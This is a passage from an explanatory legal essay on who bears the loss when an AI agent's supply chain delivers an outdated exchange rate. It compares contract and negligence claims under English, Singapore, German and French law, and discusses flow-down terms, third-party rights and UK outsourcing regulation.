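| Customer against bank | Promise of the current market rate | Succeeds without proof of carelessness |
| Customer against fintech or supplier | Negligence | Usually fails, because the loss is purely financial |
| Bank against fintech | Promise of rates no more than an hour old | Succeeds, up to any cap on liability |
| Bank against supplier | Negligence | Usually fails, for the same reason as the customer's claim |
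| Fintech against supplier | Promise of a daily file | Fails, because the supplier kept its promise |

The customer is in the best position. A company that promises a result is normally liable if it doesn't deliver, however careful it was, so the customer doesn't need to know about the supplier. The bank's standard terms might exclude liability for errors in outside data, but under Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act a court can disregard an unreasonable exclusion.

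If the companies could have foreseen such losses when they signed, the bank can recover from the fintech what it refunds to customers and what it spends correcting its report. The fintech then has nobody to claim from, because it contracted to sell hourly rates but to buy daily ones. If the fintech is insolvent or its liability is capped, the bank bears whatever it cannot recover.

The missing contract matters most when the bank sues the supplier. English courts allow negligence claims for purely financial loss mainly when the defendant has assumed responsibility to the claimant, a principle from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who used its accounts to decide whether to buy shares. A supplier that sells one file to many customers can likewise argue that it took on no duty to unknown companies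 further up the chain. In *Henderson v Merrett* (1995), Lord Goff said that a building's owner can't ordinarily sue a subcontractor for bad work in this way. His reason was that the parties chose a structure in which each is liable only to its own client, as the bank, the fintech and the supplier did.

Even if the supplier owed a duty, the bank would have to prove carelessness, and it isn't obvious what care means for an agent. Reed and colleagues propose an interim standard under which an agent should perform at least as well as a person in the same situation. A currency dealer would probably notice a rate that hadn't moved since the day before, so an agent that missed it might fail this test.

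The rules differ in other countries. German courts sometimes extend a contract's protection to an outsider, but not normally to one that has an equivalent contractual claim of its own, as the bank does against the fintech. French courts are more generous. In 2006 and 2020, France's highest civil court allowed outsiders to sue over a breach of contract that had caused them loss. In 2024 the court's commercial chamber added that the contract's limits on liability could bind the outsider too. French law still wouldn't have helped the bank here, because the supplier broke no contract.

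Better evidence wouldn't change most of these results. Ruan writes that in a modular federation the adjudicating body can use hardware signatures "to assign surgical liability". In the bank's chain, signatures could prove beyond doubt that the old rate came from the supplier, but the supplier would still owe nothing.

### Terms that pass down the chain

Companies can partly fix this by requiring each supplier to impose the same terms on the next, which lawyers call flow-down. If the fintech had bought rates on the same terms it sold them, its supplier would have broken its promise by sending an outdated rate. The fintech could then have recovered what it paid the bank, up to the amount the supplier could afford.

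Flow-down alone leaves the bank dependent on the fintech, because the bank needs a right of its own to claim directly against the supplier. Under England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, the fintech and the supplier can give it one. Their contract can identify the bank by a description, such as "any bank that receives these rates from the fintech", so the fintech can keep its client list private. Singapore has a similar law. However, the bank would be subject to the limits in the supplier's contract, and many commercial contracts exclude third-party rights with a standard clause. The construction industry often uses a separate document, a collateral warranty, in which a subcontractor makes promises directly to the building's owner.

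The bank should also ask for the right to approve the fintech's suppliers, to receive notice of their faults and to audit them. Suppliers may refuse to protect confidentiality, but regulation can give a customer more bargaining power. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires regulated firms to make sure their outsourcing providers disclose developments that could affect their service, cooperate with the regulator, and give the firm and its auditors access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that this has led providers to offer special terms for financial firms. A small fintech could use the same argument with its own supplier, since it can't sell to banks without those terms.

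Contracts work less well with the largest suppliers. For these, the UK has a "critical third parties" regime, which lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten financial stability. Designated suppliers must carry out tests, rehearse incidents and report to regulators every year. Reed and colleagues expect the main model developers to become candidates for designation. They also warn that other governments may object to British regulation of their companies, and that duties from several countries could conflict. The data supplier in the bank's chain is far too small to qualify.

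The wording of the promise matters as much as how many contracts in the chain repeat it. In the timestamp case, if every contract promised reasonable care, no one would be at fault and the customer or the bank would bear the loss. If the fintech promised instead that each rate would be within 0.1% of the market when it arrived, it would be liable for the error without anyone having to prove fault. The fintech would want the same promise from its supplier, but a supplier that earns $40,000 a year from the fintech has good reason to refuse. The fintech would then have to carry the risk itself and charge the bank for it.
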